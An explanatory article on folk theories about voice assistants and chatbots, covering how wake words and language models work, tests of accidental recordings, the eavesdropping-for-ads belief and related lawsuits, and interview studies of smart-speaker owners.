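# Folk theories of AI assistants and how they shape public trust

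## What folk theories are and how AI assistants work

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests through a phone or smart speaker. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistants. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to act as an assistant. People can use either product without knowing how it works, and they come up with their own explanations, such as that the speaker is always listening, or that the chatbot looks up its answers or has feelings.

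Researchers use the term "folk theory" for an informal, often partial explanation that people use to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. A related term, "mental model", refers to one person's working picture of a system's parts and what each part does. A mental model that many people share is a folk theory.

### Folk theories before AI assistants

In *Concepts and Folk Theories* (2011), the psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare defined folk theories as intuitive causal theories "that people construct to explain, interpret, and intervene in the world around them". In *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz found this definition too strict because it assumes that a theory always names a cause. Their wider definition includes informal theories about a system's effects, as well as opinions and attitudes, as long as they guide how people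 react. They analysed 102,827 English-language tweets from February 2016, when users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter against a false news report that Twitter would reorder its timeline by algorithm. Most of the theories in those tweets treated the algorithm as an outside force acting on Twitter, and only some described a mechanism.

The choice of definition affects how many people count as holding a folk theory. Someone who says "my phone listens to me" but cannot say what happens to the sound afterwards holds one only under the wider definition.

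An older study of home heating shows how a wrong theory can still guide people well. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories in use. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The valve theory treats the dial like a gas pedal, so turning it further makes the heat come faster. Engineers favor the feedback theory because the furnace runs at one speed and a higher setting only keeps it running longer.

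Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he had little evidence for this. At least five of the 12 people he questioned closely gave the theory in full or in part. He also had a study of 38 rural houses in Wales, where 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm faster with the thermostat turned all the way up, and unpublished answers from 43 students in Massachusetts.

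The valve theory still leads to some good decisions. People who hold it expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, which is true because a cooler house loses less heat through its walls, so they have a reason to turn the dial down at night. One informant described a husband who reasoned from the feedback theory and wrongly concluded that reheating the house would use up whatever the lower setting had saved. But the valve theory also seems to lead people to adjust the dial a good deal more than they need to.

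Kempton's most articulate valve theorist, a well-educated man he calls Bill, described himself as "ignorant" about thermostats but laid out a complete theory with rules for using it. During the interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory. These anecdotes suggest caution in research on AI assistants, because people who say they have no idea how Alexa works may still act on a definite theory of it, and one correct explanation may not change that theory.

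### What a voice assistant does with sound

A voice assistant uses a wake word to detect when someone is addressing it. This is the word or phrase that a device listens for before it starts recording and sending speech. In Apple's account of the Siri system it shipped with iOS 17, a low-power processor in the phone continuously analyses the microphone signal. The sound is held in a ring buffer, a small store in which new audio overwrites old. A compact model scores how closely the sound matches "Siri" or "Hey Siri", and the phone discards audio without a match. If there is a possible match, a larger model checks it again, a speaker-recognition model compares the voice with the owner's, and further models examine the whole utterance for signs that the person was talking to somebody else.

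Each of these checks compares a score with a threshold, and each can make mistakes. A misactivation is a recording that starts because the detector matched some other sound to the wake word. Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" as phrases that can set Siri off. A stricter threshold would produce fewer misactivations but more ignored requests, so designers have to accept some of both. Apple's *Hey Siri*, an earlier article, explains that the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, so that Siri responds when the user repeats the phrase. Outside researchers have measured how many misactivations occur.

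When an Alexa device detects the wake word, a light comes on and the device streams audio to Amazon's servers, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* adds that the servers check for the wake word again and cut the stream if they do not find it, though some audio has already left the house by then. If they do find it, Amazon's software transcribes the request, acts on it and closes the stream when it detects that the exchange has ended.

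Amazon keeps recordings and transcripts of conversations with Alexa in the user's account history. Users can delete them or have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months. Users can also choose not to save recordings, but Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat. Even after users delete their data, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response, such as orders and reminders, and may keep using systems it trained on the data. Amazon also says that people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions to correct the software.

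The wake-word rule has exceptions. Follow Up Mode lets a user make further requests without repeating the word, and Amazon switches it on for people who join Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. Owners can also set some devices to detect smoke alarms or breaking glass. A button on the device disconnects power from the microphones. These details come from Amazon, and it would take an outside test to show whether the devices work as described.

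These arrangements also change. On 28 March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that had let some Alexa users have their commands processed on the device itself. Amazon says that only speech after an activation, plus the fraction of a second before it, goes to the cloud. The headline of Reid's (2025) article on the change, *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*, goes further, and a reader who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that the speaker now transmits everything in the room. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, argues that users of social platforms must keep re-evaluating their folk theories because the platforms keep changing. Alexa owners must do the same, since a belief about local processing that was correct in February 2025 was out of date by April.

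"Always listening" therefore covers several different claims. The microphone does stay on, and software analyses the sound all the time. The companies say the device does not keep or send all of this sound. The device does sometimes send speech that nobody meant for it. A further claim, the eavesdropping belief, is that devices listen to offline conversations to target advertising. People who hold this belief often point to a conversation-related ad, one that seems to match something they recently talked about offline.

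Amazon does use requests to Alexa for advertising. In Amazon's own example, a user asks Alexa to order paper towels and then sees or hears ads for cleaning products. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* describes work by Umar Iqbal, a researcher at the university, on how Amazon infers people's interests from their use of smart speakers and targets ads accordingly. Someone who says "I told Alexa something and then got an ad for it" may well be right, and could easily come to believe that the speaker also eavesdrops on dinner-table talk to target ads.

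### What a chatbot is made of

Alexa+ can summarise files and may remember that a user likes Thai food, so questions about memory now arise for smart speakers as well as chatbots. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly describes the parts involved, using four distinctions.

Lin's account starts with training. Developers show a model enormous amounts of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to minimize the average of −log *p*. This value is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half and 4.6 for a token given a probability of one in a hundred. Developers then adjust the same weights by training the model on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better.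 After that, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

The public uses a product built around those weights. For each reply, the product's software assembles an input from the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has fetched. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Some products also let the model call tools. For example, the model may output a search query, which other software runs before adding the results to the context. Lin's first distinction, between the training objective and the deployed system, explains why "the chatbot looks answers up" is sometimes true. Some replies draw on a search and others come from the weights alone, but the two can read alike. In one test that Lin cites, adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%.

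The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A separate rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Lin distinguishes the range of possible continuations a model has learned from the one sample a user sees. Judging a model by a single reply confuses the two.

He distinguishes three kinds of memory. The weights hold a compressed, lossy trace of the training text. The context window holds the current conversation. The company may also keep profiles, saved notes, documents and logs outside the model, and its software can insert some of these into later conversations. When a chatbot greets a user with a fact from last month, it is usually because the product stored a note and put it back into the context, not because the model's weights changed. The company may also use logged conversations to train a later model, so the belief that "it learns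 from my chats" can be true of that model even if the current model's weights stay the same during the conversation.

Lin's last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency, which means having beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own. He derives six misconceptions from the four distinctions and grants that each misconception contains some truth.

| Misconception | What is right about it | What it misses |
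|---|---|---|
| It is "just autocomplete" or a "stochastic parrot" | Developers do train the base model to predict the next token | Further training and tools change what the system can do |
| It gives "the average of the internet" | The model learns patterns from a huge body of text | It learns many possible continuations; bland replies largely reflect product settings |
| It only repeats its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
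| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and products may add storage | The answer depends on the product and the company's policy |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the weights that also hold knowledge and skill |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like body or mind | Skill does not prove a mind, and the training method does not prove a lack of understanding |

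### Experts have folk theories too

Half of the misconceptions on this list belittle the technology, and they are at least as common in educated conversation as the belief that the machine has feelings. In Lin's view, "folk" describes a way of explaining, not how sophisticated the speaker is. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors used "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale, data and harms of language models. The phrase became a folk theory when people took it out of that argument and used it as a full account of what such systems can do.

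Some psychological evidence suggests that training does not eliminate intuition. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* describes experiments in which biologists under time pressure fell back on the intuition that plants are not alive, and physical scientists endorsed statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe".

People who dismiss AI assistants as "just autocomplete" wrongly infer what the assistants can do from how they were trained. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, still worked by predicting tokens, but it scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who expects nothing from a text predictor would have misjudged its usefulness, and would probably also underestimate the harm such a system could do. In Lin's view, the opposite error pulls public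 debate towards the rights of machines before anyone has grounds for it.

The opposite error is usually called anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Anthropomorphism can accompany a good theory. A Michigan farmer told Kempton that once the heat "gets up there", "she'll kick off automatically", and Kempton inferred from remarks like this that people pictured the thermostat as a little person with a switch. This picture belongs to the feedback theory, which engineers accept. Whether a human picture misleads people depends on the predictions they draw from it.

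### Beliefs with an answer and beliefs in dispute

People's beliefs about AI assistants can be right or wrong on factual questions, such as whether an Echo uploads speech without a wake word. To investigate, an engineer can record the device's network traffic, or a court can order the company to produce documents. Whether a chatbot ran a search before replying and whether its maker stores conversations are also factual questions, although outsiders may have trouble finding the answers, which can differ between two settings of the same product.

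Sentience is the capacity to have feelings or experiences, but surveys define it differently, so their figures mean little without the definition. Scholars disagree about what consciousness requires, and therefore about whether an AI system could be conscious. Some tie it to the way a system processes information, which a computer might share, and others to a living body. Lin states that current models have no phenomenal consciousness because they lack a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state. His argument settles the question only for people who already agree that consciousness requires these things. He also writes that his framework leaves open whether such models understand, have agency or deserve moral standing. His first three distinctions are therefore useful for judging beliefs about how chatbots work, but his claim about consciousness is disputed.

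Whether ChatGPT has experiences is an open question, so it would be a mistake to mark survey respondents wrong for thinking that it might. Their reasons can still be poor. For example, a chatbot's statement that it feels sad is weak evidence, since its makers trained it on human writing and can train it to sound warm.

Mind attribution means crediting a system with mental states, which can be divided into intelligence (reasoning, planning) and experience (emotion, consciousness). A person can think a chatbot is good at planning and still feel sure that it has no conscious experience.

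### Kinds of trust

Trust is a person's expectation that a system, or the company behind it, will do what they need without harming them. A person can trust the system without trusting the company. An Alexa owner, for example, may be confident that the weather forecast is right but have no confidence in what Amazon does with the recording. Survey answers to the single question "Do you trust AI?" don't distinguish between the two kinds of trust. The belief that assistants eavesdrop mainly affects trust in the company, while the belief that a chatbot looks everything up mainly affects trust in its answers.

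Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not the user claims to trust it. A student with a deadline may copy an answer she doubts. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, so that people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This requires more than accepting answers at the same rate as the system gets them right. Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer makes the right call 80 times. A user who accepts 80 answers at random makes the right call only 68 times on average, by accepting 64 correct answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. To do better than accepting everything, a user needs some idea of when the system fails, which a good mental model could provide.

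Two medical trials that Lin describes show that people can have access to a good AI system without using it well. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases, the clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the clinician then received an AI-written synthesis. Accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources, and Lin credits the new workflow for the improvement. These scores don't measure how much the physicians trusted the model, and a new procedure can change what people do with an answer without changing their opinion of the machine.

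## Technical tests and court records on whether devices listen

A smart speaker's microphone does stay on, so the remaining claims to check are about what happens to the sound. Outside researchers have counted mistaken recordings, and the companies have admitted that staff listen to some of what their assistants record. Amazon uses what people say to Alexa to choose ads, but nobody has shown that any company does the same with overheard conversations.

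### Recordings made by mistake

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) counted how often smart speakers activated when no one had said the wake word. They shut seven devices running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Microsoft's Cortana in a cabinet and played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, just over a million words. They used the closed captions to check whether anyone on screen had said the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Cortana speaker was not on sale.

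The team watched for misactivations by filming the lights on the devices, checking the logs of recordings that Amazon and Google show to account holders, and measuring traffic with a router. The speakers encrypt what they send, so the team judged the traffic by its data rate. For each device, they set a threshold halfway between the largest burst it sent during a week of silence and the smallest peak it sent while answering a test question. For the Google Home Mini, these were 41.7 and 50.5 kilobytes a second, so they counted any burst above 46.1 as speech leaving the house. The method failed for Apple's HomePod, which sent bursts of up to 145.9 kilobytes a second when idle and sometimes needed only 6.9 to answer a question.

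The highest rate the researchers saw was 0.95 misactivations an hour. On the American devices, 54 moments in the 134 hours set off the Cortana speaker in at least one of the two playings, compared with 53 for an Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word and 51 for the HomePod. Most misactivations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. The same clip typically set off the device in less than a quarter of the repeat runs, so an owner would struggle to learn which words to avoid. They found no sign of secret wake words.

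For the Amazon and Google speakers, camera footage of the light matched the company's log for 96.4% to 99.3% of misactivations. In four cases the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of those, network traffic suggested that the speaker had still sent audio. Dubois and colleagues considered such cases too rare to suggest secret recording. On these models, the light is usually a reliable sign of activation, though owners can miss it when they aren't watching.

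These figures come from tests run in 2019 and early 2020 with new accounts and television dialogue in hundreds of voices, so they are a rough guide to what happens in a home today. TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* gave the rate as "up to 19 times a day", which seems to come from preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues replaced in July 2020. Any daily figure depends on how many hours of talk the device is exposed to.

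Mistakes can have worse results than sending a few seconds of audio to a company's server. A fault in the Google Home Mini once made it send audio to Google continuously, and in 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, sent a family's conversation to one of their contacts. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew the option to process audio on the device, so owners who had used it now send Amazon audio from accidental activations as well as their requests.

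### Staff who hear recordings

In 2019, according to GearBrain, journalists revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had workers listen to samples of recordings to find out why the assistants made mistakes. Some of these workers were contractors, and Dubois and colleagues mention that contractors heard private and intimate moments. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and judged that 153 of them should not have been made, because nobody had said the wake phrase.

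The companies did not dispute that people listened. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission first. So a person who believed in 2018 that a stranger might hear what she said near her phone was right, though most technically informed people would probably have called the belief paranoid. The review programmes had no known connection to advertising.

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked it to delete what their children said. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The FTC did not accuse Amazon of eavesdropping to sell ads, so the case is more relevant to another folk theory, that pressing "delete" removes everything.

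### Looking for speech in the traffic of phone apps

Phones run dozens of apps from other companies, which creates a problem that smart speakers mostly don't have. In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) looked for apps that secretly upload sound, pictures or video. They scanned the code of 17,260 Android apps, most from Google Play and the rest from three Chinese stores, and found that 43.8% asked for permission to record audio.

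The researchers then picked out 9,100 apps that seemed more likely to leak and ran them on ten real phones. For each app, a program tapped and swiped at random for up to 16 minutes. They sent the traffic through a server that removed the standard encryption, and searched the contents for the byte patterns that mark the start of a media file. A JPEG, for instance, begins with the bytes FF D8 FF. They tested the method on their own app and recovered every file it uploaded except raw, uncompressed audio, which has no such marker.

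No app uploaded audio during the tests, but the team found 21 cases of apps sending pictures or video. It classed 12 as leaks, either because users would not have expected the upload or because the app sent it unencrypted. GoPuff, a delivery app, recorded its own screen from the moment a user opened it and sent the video to an analytics firm called Appsee. Android did not require permission for this kind of screen capture. A customer who suspected GoPuff of spying on her would have been right, although the app was recording its screen rather than using the microphone.

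The test was better at catching careless apps than careful ones:

| How speech might leave a phone | Would Pan and colleagues have caught it? |
|---|---|
| An app in use uploads an ordinary sound file | Yes |
| An app turns speech into text on the phone and sends the text | No. Two voice-assistant apps they tried worked this way |
| An app records while running in the background | No. They left background activity out |
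| An app scrambles the recording before sending it | Probably not, though they inspected uploads of 100 kilobytes or more by hand |
| The operating system itself sends the speech | No. They looked only for leaks by apps |
| Any of these on an iPhone | No. They tested only Android |

### Whether an eavesdropper could stay hidden

Some news outlets reported the app study as a refutation of the eavesdropping belief. Kröger and Raschke (2019), in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, objected that the study could have exposed only "highly unsophisticated" attempts at eavesdropping. They agree that no one has found evidence of companies eavesdropping to target ads, but argue that no one has ruled it out.

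Much of Kröger and Raschke's paper deals with whether phones and servers could handle the recording. Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, had argued that constant recording would overwhelm both, and that even a keyword search would mean listening for millions of product names. Kröger and Raschke reply that an app could wait for a few words that signal interest, such as "love" or "enjoyed", and analyse only the speech around them. It could record at low quality, do most of the processing on the phone and send a short piece of text. A patent already exists for a similar method for targeted advertising, which makes it hard to call the idea absurd, though companies patent many things they never build.

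Researchers have also described a way to pick up speech without the microphone. Speech very slightly vibrates a phone's motion sensors, which apps could read without asking permission. This method looks much weaker than using the microphone. Android limited one such sensor to 200 readings a second, enough to represent vibrations of up to 100 hertz directly, while the basic pitch of human voices runs from about 85 to 255 hertz. Experimenters found ways around part of this limit, but they recognised only small sets of words, played through loudspeakers. In one experiment the loudspeaker stood on the same surface as the phone, and that surface may have carried the vibrations.

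The best precedent for the suspicion that devices listen is the ultrasonic beacon, a signal too high-pitched for people to hear. Some shops and broadcasters play these beacons so that an app can work out where its user is or what is on television. Pan and colleagues cite a study that found 234 apps on Google Play constantly monitoring for them. Kröger and Raschke add that some apps could do this while the phone was locked in a pocket, often without properly informing the owner. The apps listened for a coded tone and did not need to understand speech, but companies were still using phone microphones to track consumers, through apps that had passed the stores' checks.

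Kröger and Raschke decline to estimate how likely eavesdropping is, and their argument gives no basis for an estimate. It also implies that if a traffic test finds nothing, that is weaker evidence against eavesdropping the more skilled the eavesdropper is assumed to be. Better access to the phone makes such tests somewhat more informative. For *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026), researchers removed Apple's software restrictions from an iPhone so that they could decrypt its traffic, then acted as a busy owner who declines to share data whenever prompted. They were studying tracking in Apple's app store, but an investigator could use the same approach to look for transcripts as well as sound files.

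### Ads that follow what people tell an assistant

Another kind of test is to compare the ads people see. If speech influences advertising, people who mentioned a topic should see different ads from people who did not, regardless of how the data was sent or how well it was hidden.

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Your Echos are Heard*, tested whether what people say to Amazon's Echo speakers affects how advertisers target them. They invented several owners, each with an interest in one category of product, and a control owner with none, and gave each a separate Echo. They recorded which servers the devices contacted, then compared the ads each owner received and the prices advertisers bid in automated ad auctions. Advertisers bid up to 30 times more to reach owners who had revealed interests to Alexa than to reach the control owner. Since the owners differed in what they had told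 Alexa, the gap is good evidence that their speech influenced the bids.

As many as 41 advertisers also matched cookies with Amazon, according to WashU. A cookie is an identifier stored in a browser, and two companies that match theirs can recognise the same person in each other's records. Those 41 advertisers matched cookies with 247 other companies. The researchers thought Amazon had not clearly disclosed its use of Alexa requests for ad targeting, and Amazon confirmed to The Verge that it uses voice data from people's interactions with Alexa.

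Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran 1,171 experiments on the three main assistants for *Echoes of Privacy* and found that Google and Amazon profiled users, while Siri produced no interest labels.

In both studies the speech was addressed to the assistant. To test the eavesdropping belief with the same design, researchers would have people chat about cat food near some phones and about something else near others, then compare the ads. Finding no difference would not rule out eavesdropping by every company, because an eavesdropper might target only some phones or wait weeks before showing the ads. A difference that other teams could reproduce would be very hard to explain without eavesdropping. Some of the people whose reports Kröger and Raschke collected say they have triggered ads this way at home. But someone who picks a topic, talks about it and then watches for the ad has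 no comparison group, and is likely to notice an ad they would otherwise have missed.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Two large lawsuits combined the well-supported claim that assistants record people after activating by mistake with the unsupported claim that the recordings are used for advertising. In the first, Siri users alleged that Apple had recorded private conversations after Siri activated by mistake and disclosed them to others, including advertisers. Two plaintiffs said they had mentioned Air Jordan shoes and the restaurant chain Olive Garden and then seen ads for them. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025. It denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold it to anyone.

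Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant, including that the company had used accidental recordings to target ads. It also denied wrongdoing.

In a settlement the defendant pays and the plaintiffs drop their claims, so no judge or jury decides whether the allegations were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because years of litigation would cost more, and the reason can't be inferred from the size of the payment. Here the plaintiffs were plainly right that assistants make mistaken recordings, which Dubois and colleagues had measured. Their examples of the shoes and the restaurant are the same sort of anecdote that people post online, and Apple's payment did not make them stronger evidence of a link to advertising.

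### "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing company, said outright that it targeted ads using overheard conversations. It began selling a service called "Active Listening" to small businesses in 2023. Gizmodo's *FTC Fines Marketers Nearly $1 Million for Not Actually Listening* quotes the company's website: "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You."

A device must monitor sound to catch its wake word, but it can discard whatever does not match. Cox reasoned that this monitoring means the device cannot ignore everything else people say, an easy mistake for anyone who knows only that the microphone stays on. According to the FTC's August 2026 complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox coached its staff to tell doubtful customers that Alexa, Google and Samsung were among 570 sources of data. If customers asked whether this was legal, staff said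 that consumers had agreed to it in the terms they accept when they install an app.

The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and its partners instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and resold them at a large markup. A business that paid to reach people within ten miles of Orlando could get addresses from all over the country.

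Cox and two smaller firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the orders against them run for 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that all three neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's account supports the sceptics, but it remains an allegation, because this settlement is no more proof than Apple's was. It is still better supported than most allegations. The FTC stated that collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law, and that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to something so invasive. It could therefore have brought a serious charge if it had found real listening, but it charged the firms with lying to customers instead.

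The company's own documents also suggest that it was selling ordinary targeted advertising. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *6 posts tagged “microphone-ads-conspiracy”*, includes his 2024 reading of the leaked sales slides. Near the end of the slides, Cox instructs customers to upload data on past buyers, choose keywords and put a tracking pixel on their website, which are all standard steps in targeted advertising. Willison also quotes an earlier statement in which Cox said that its businesses "do not listen to any conversations". Cox told the public this while it was telling customers, or had recently told them, that it did listen.

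### How an ad can match a conversation without a microphone

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation that often criticises technology companies, agrees with Willison. Its *Is my phone listening to me?* attributes most of these ads to how much advertisers already know. Cookies track people across websites. Phones send out Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals containing identifiers that companies can use to track a device's movements. Data brokers combine online behaviour with facts such as a person's age, address and car. Pan and colleagues found Facebook's code in 48% of the apps they scanned, which gives an idea of how widely one company can spread its code, although that code does not always run.

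Advertisers can also infer a person's interests from other people's behavior. EFF gives the example of someone who sees ads for bedsheets because a member of their household looked at bedsheets online the night before. The two may well have talked about it, and the person who sees the ad remembers the conversation but doesn't know about the search. Something similar could happen between friends if a platform connects them through their contact lists or because their phones are often in the same place. An advertiser may also notice that people who buy a certain mattress tend to buy sheets soon afterwards, when they are also likely to be talking about sheets.

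Coincidence also explains some matches between ads and conversations. Suppose a person sees 100 ads a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching something he talked about that day. Over a month he should expect three matches, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show that matches can be common even when each one is unlikely. He will remember the matches and forget the other ads. Sometimes an ad he barely noticed prompts the conversation, and he feels spied on when he sees the ad again.

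Many people who reported such ads said they had never searched for or written about the products, which also did not fit the advertising they usually get. This is evidence against targeting based on their own browsing, but weaker evidence against the other explanations. They can't know what a friend searched for or what a data broker has on file, and an ad that fits nothing in a person's profile is consistent with coincidence.

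### What a company's denial is worth

Christo Wilson helped run the study that found no app uploading audio, but he still told CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018) that the fear of listening phones is "probably a rational fear", because phones have microphones that apps can use and companies are known to collect a lot of data from them. Kröger and Raschke stress that outsiders cannot inspect all the software in an iPhone or Android phone, and that nothing on the device supervises the operating system. Companies have also given users reason to distrust them. Their staff listened to recordings before most users knew, and Iqbal and colleagues had to infer from ad prices what Amazon had not clearly disclosed.

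The review *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) concludes that devices "can, and in some documented cases do, surreptitiously record private conversations". It links this largely to assistants that monitor sound for a wake word, and to microphones that intruders or companies might exploit. Misactivations and security holes are real, but neither is the same as a company deliberately recording conversations to sell ads. A reader who takes the review's conclusion as support for the eavesdropping belief would be conflating separate claims, much as Cox did.

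Willison thinks the strongest evidence against eavesdropping is that, after so many years, nobody has produced an experiment that shows it happening. He compares this to the million-dollar prize that the magician James Randi offered for proof of paranormal powers, which no one ever won. This is a fair argument against widespread eavesdropping, which would involve millions of phones and require many people to keep quiet, but it is weaker against a small or brief operation.

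EFF tells worried readers, "If you feel like you're being surveilled, that's because you are." Kröger and Raschke similarly argue that it makes little difference to people whether a company learns something from their conversations or from other sources. Willison thinks the difference matters a great deal. People who believe they are being secretly recorded may stop trusting their phones, overlook the tracking that does take place, or decide that nothing can be done because society seems to tolerate even secret recording. They may also campaign for the wrong law, since a ban on secret recording would not affect data brokers' business.

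## Interviews with users and non-users of voice assistants

People who live with a smart speaker judge it by how it behaves at home, by the news and by their opinion of Amazon or Google, since few of them ever see a test of its network traffic. Researchers have to interview people at length to learn how they reason about the device, and they did much of this work between 2017 and 2019, when the speakers were still a novelty.

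*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) compared 17 users of smart speakers with 17 people who had considered getting one and decided against it. The study took place around the University of Michigan in summer 2017. The users kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but didn't, and when it activated by mistake. The researchers then interviewed them at home. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, and asked about it directly only if a participant had not already raised it. They turned away non-users whose main objection was price.

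### Reasons for refusing a smart speaker

Nine of the 17 non-users saw too little use for the device. The other eight objected, without prompting, to having a company's microphone in their home. One suspected hidden back doors and pointed out that a company can change its terms whenever it likes. "You basically have to take the company at their word," this participant said. Two others trusted the companies to record only commands but still objected because they worried that someone else might listen in, since hackers had already broken into Yahoo and into baby monitors.

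One non-user accepted that a phone could listen too, but felt there was "no choice in the matter" with a phone, whereas a speaker was easy to do without. One of the 13 users interviewed for *Alexa, are you spying on me?* (Chalhoub and Flechais, 2020) made the same comparison but reasoned that a speaker's microphone makes little difference to someone who already owns a smartphone.

### Why owners were not worried

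Most of the owners Lau and colleagues interviewed thought the speaker recorded only their commands. Three of them cited the log in the companion app, which lists the recordings the company has kept. This was a sensible check, since Dubois and colleagues later found that the logs for Amazon and Google speakers almost always matched the light on the device. But the company compiles the log, and one non-user said that seeing it would not show whether the speaker also recorded other conversations. Six users had noticed their speakers activating by mistake, but found it funny.

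Other owners argued that nobody could store or search so much sound. One thought it would take enormous computing power to find the "few things in there that might have some relevance". A former Facebook product manager made much the same argument about phones, so laypeople are not the only ones who hold this theory. The argument about storage is weak, because speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second takes up about 7 megabytes an hour. A household that talked for five hours a day would produce around 13 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Lau and colleagues add that a company could record everything about particular people if somebody compelled it to. These owners were roughly right about what the speaker sent, but for a poor reason, like people who turn the thermostat down at night because they think it works like a gas pedal.

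Two users accepted the possibility that the speaker records everything. One assumed it already did, because the companies "haven't found all the use cases yet" and would want the data later. The other believed it recorded only commands but added, "if I am wrong, I don't care". Lau and colleagues noticed that users tended to argue both that the company could not record everything and that the recordings would interest nobody if it did. The researchers took this as a sign of unease about trading privacy for convenience. They may be right, but the second argument is also a logical fallback in case the first is wrong.

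Users in several studies thought they were too dull to spy on. For *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* (2017), Zeng, Mare and Roesner interviewed 15 people who lived with internet-connected lights, locks and cameras, 13 of whom had an Echo or a Google Home. One had read about hackers taking over light bulbs but said that in their small town, "No one is going to pull up to my house". Five of Chalhoub and Flechais's 13 users said they had nothing to hide, and another said, "We're not a person of particular importance."

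The theory that uninteresting people are safe from spying assumes that spies pick their victims one by one. Zeng and colleagues point out that many attacks are not aimed at anyone in particular. The Mirai malware, for example, took over large numbers of connected devices and used them to disrupt the internet for millions of people. Some of Lau and colleagues' participants had said that nobody would care to go through their voice snippets. But the companies' reviewers did go through such snippets to correct the assistants' mistakes, and recordings from a boring household are as useful for that as any others.

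All 13 of Chalhoub and Flechais's participants trusted the manufacturer to keep their data secure. In Zeng and colleagues' interviews, nine people mentioned companies as a possible threat, but eight of them were not concerned. Owners told Lau and colleagues that a large company has the resources to protect data and would lose customers if it failed. But some apparent trust is closer to resignation. Two users had made an effort to avoid the big technology companies but gave up because the alternatives took too much time. One of them then bought a Google phone and reinstalled everything. Six of the 17 users had either never connected the speaker with privacy or tried not to think about it. Interviews can distinguish these people from those who trust Amazon, which is hard to do from Echo ownership alone.

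### Where people think their words go

Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, asked 17 users to explain, one task at a time, how their assistant carried out a request and what happened to the data afterwards. They held the interviews in January and February 2019. Most people's explanations left out at least one of the companies involved:

| Request | What most people described | How it normally worked |
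|---|---|---|
| A weather report or an alarm | The speaker works out the answer itself (10 of the 13 who used such features) | Amazon's or Google's servers interpret the request and send back a reply |
| A song from Spotify or a ride from Uber | Nobody beyond Amazon or Google plays a part (10 of 11) | Amazon or Google passes the request to a server that the other company controls |
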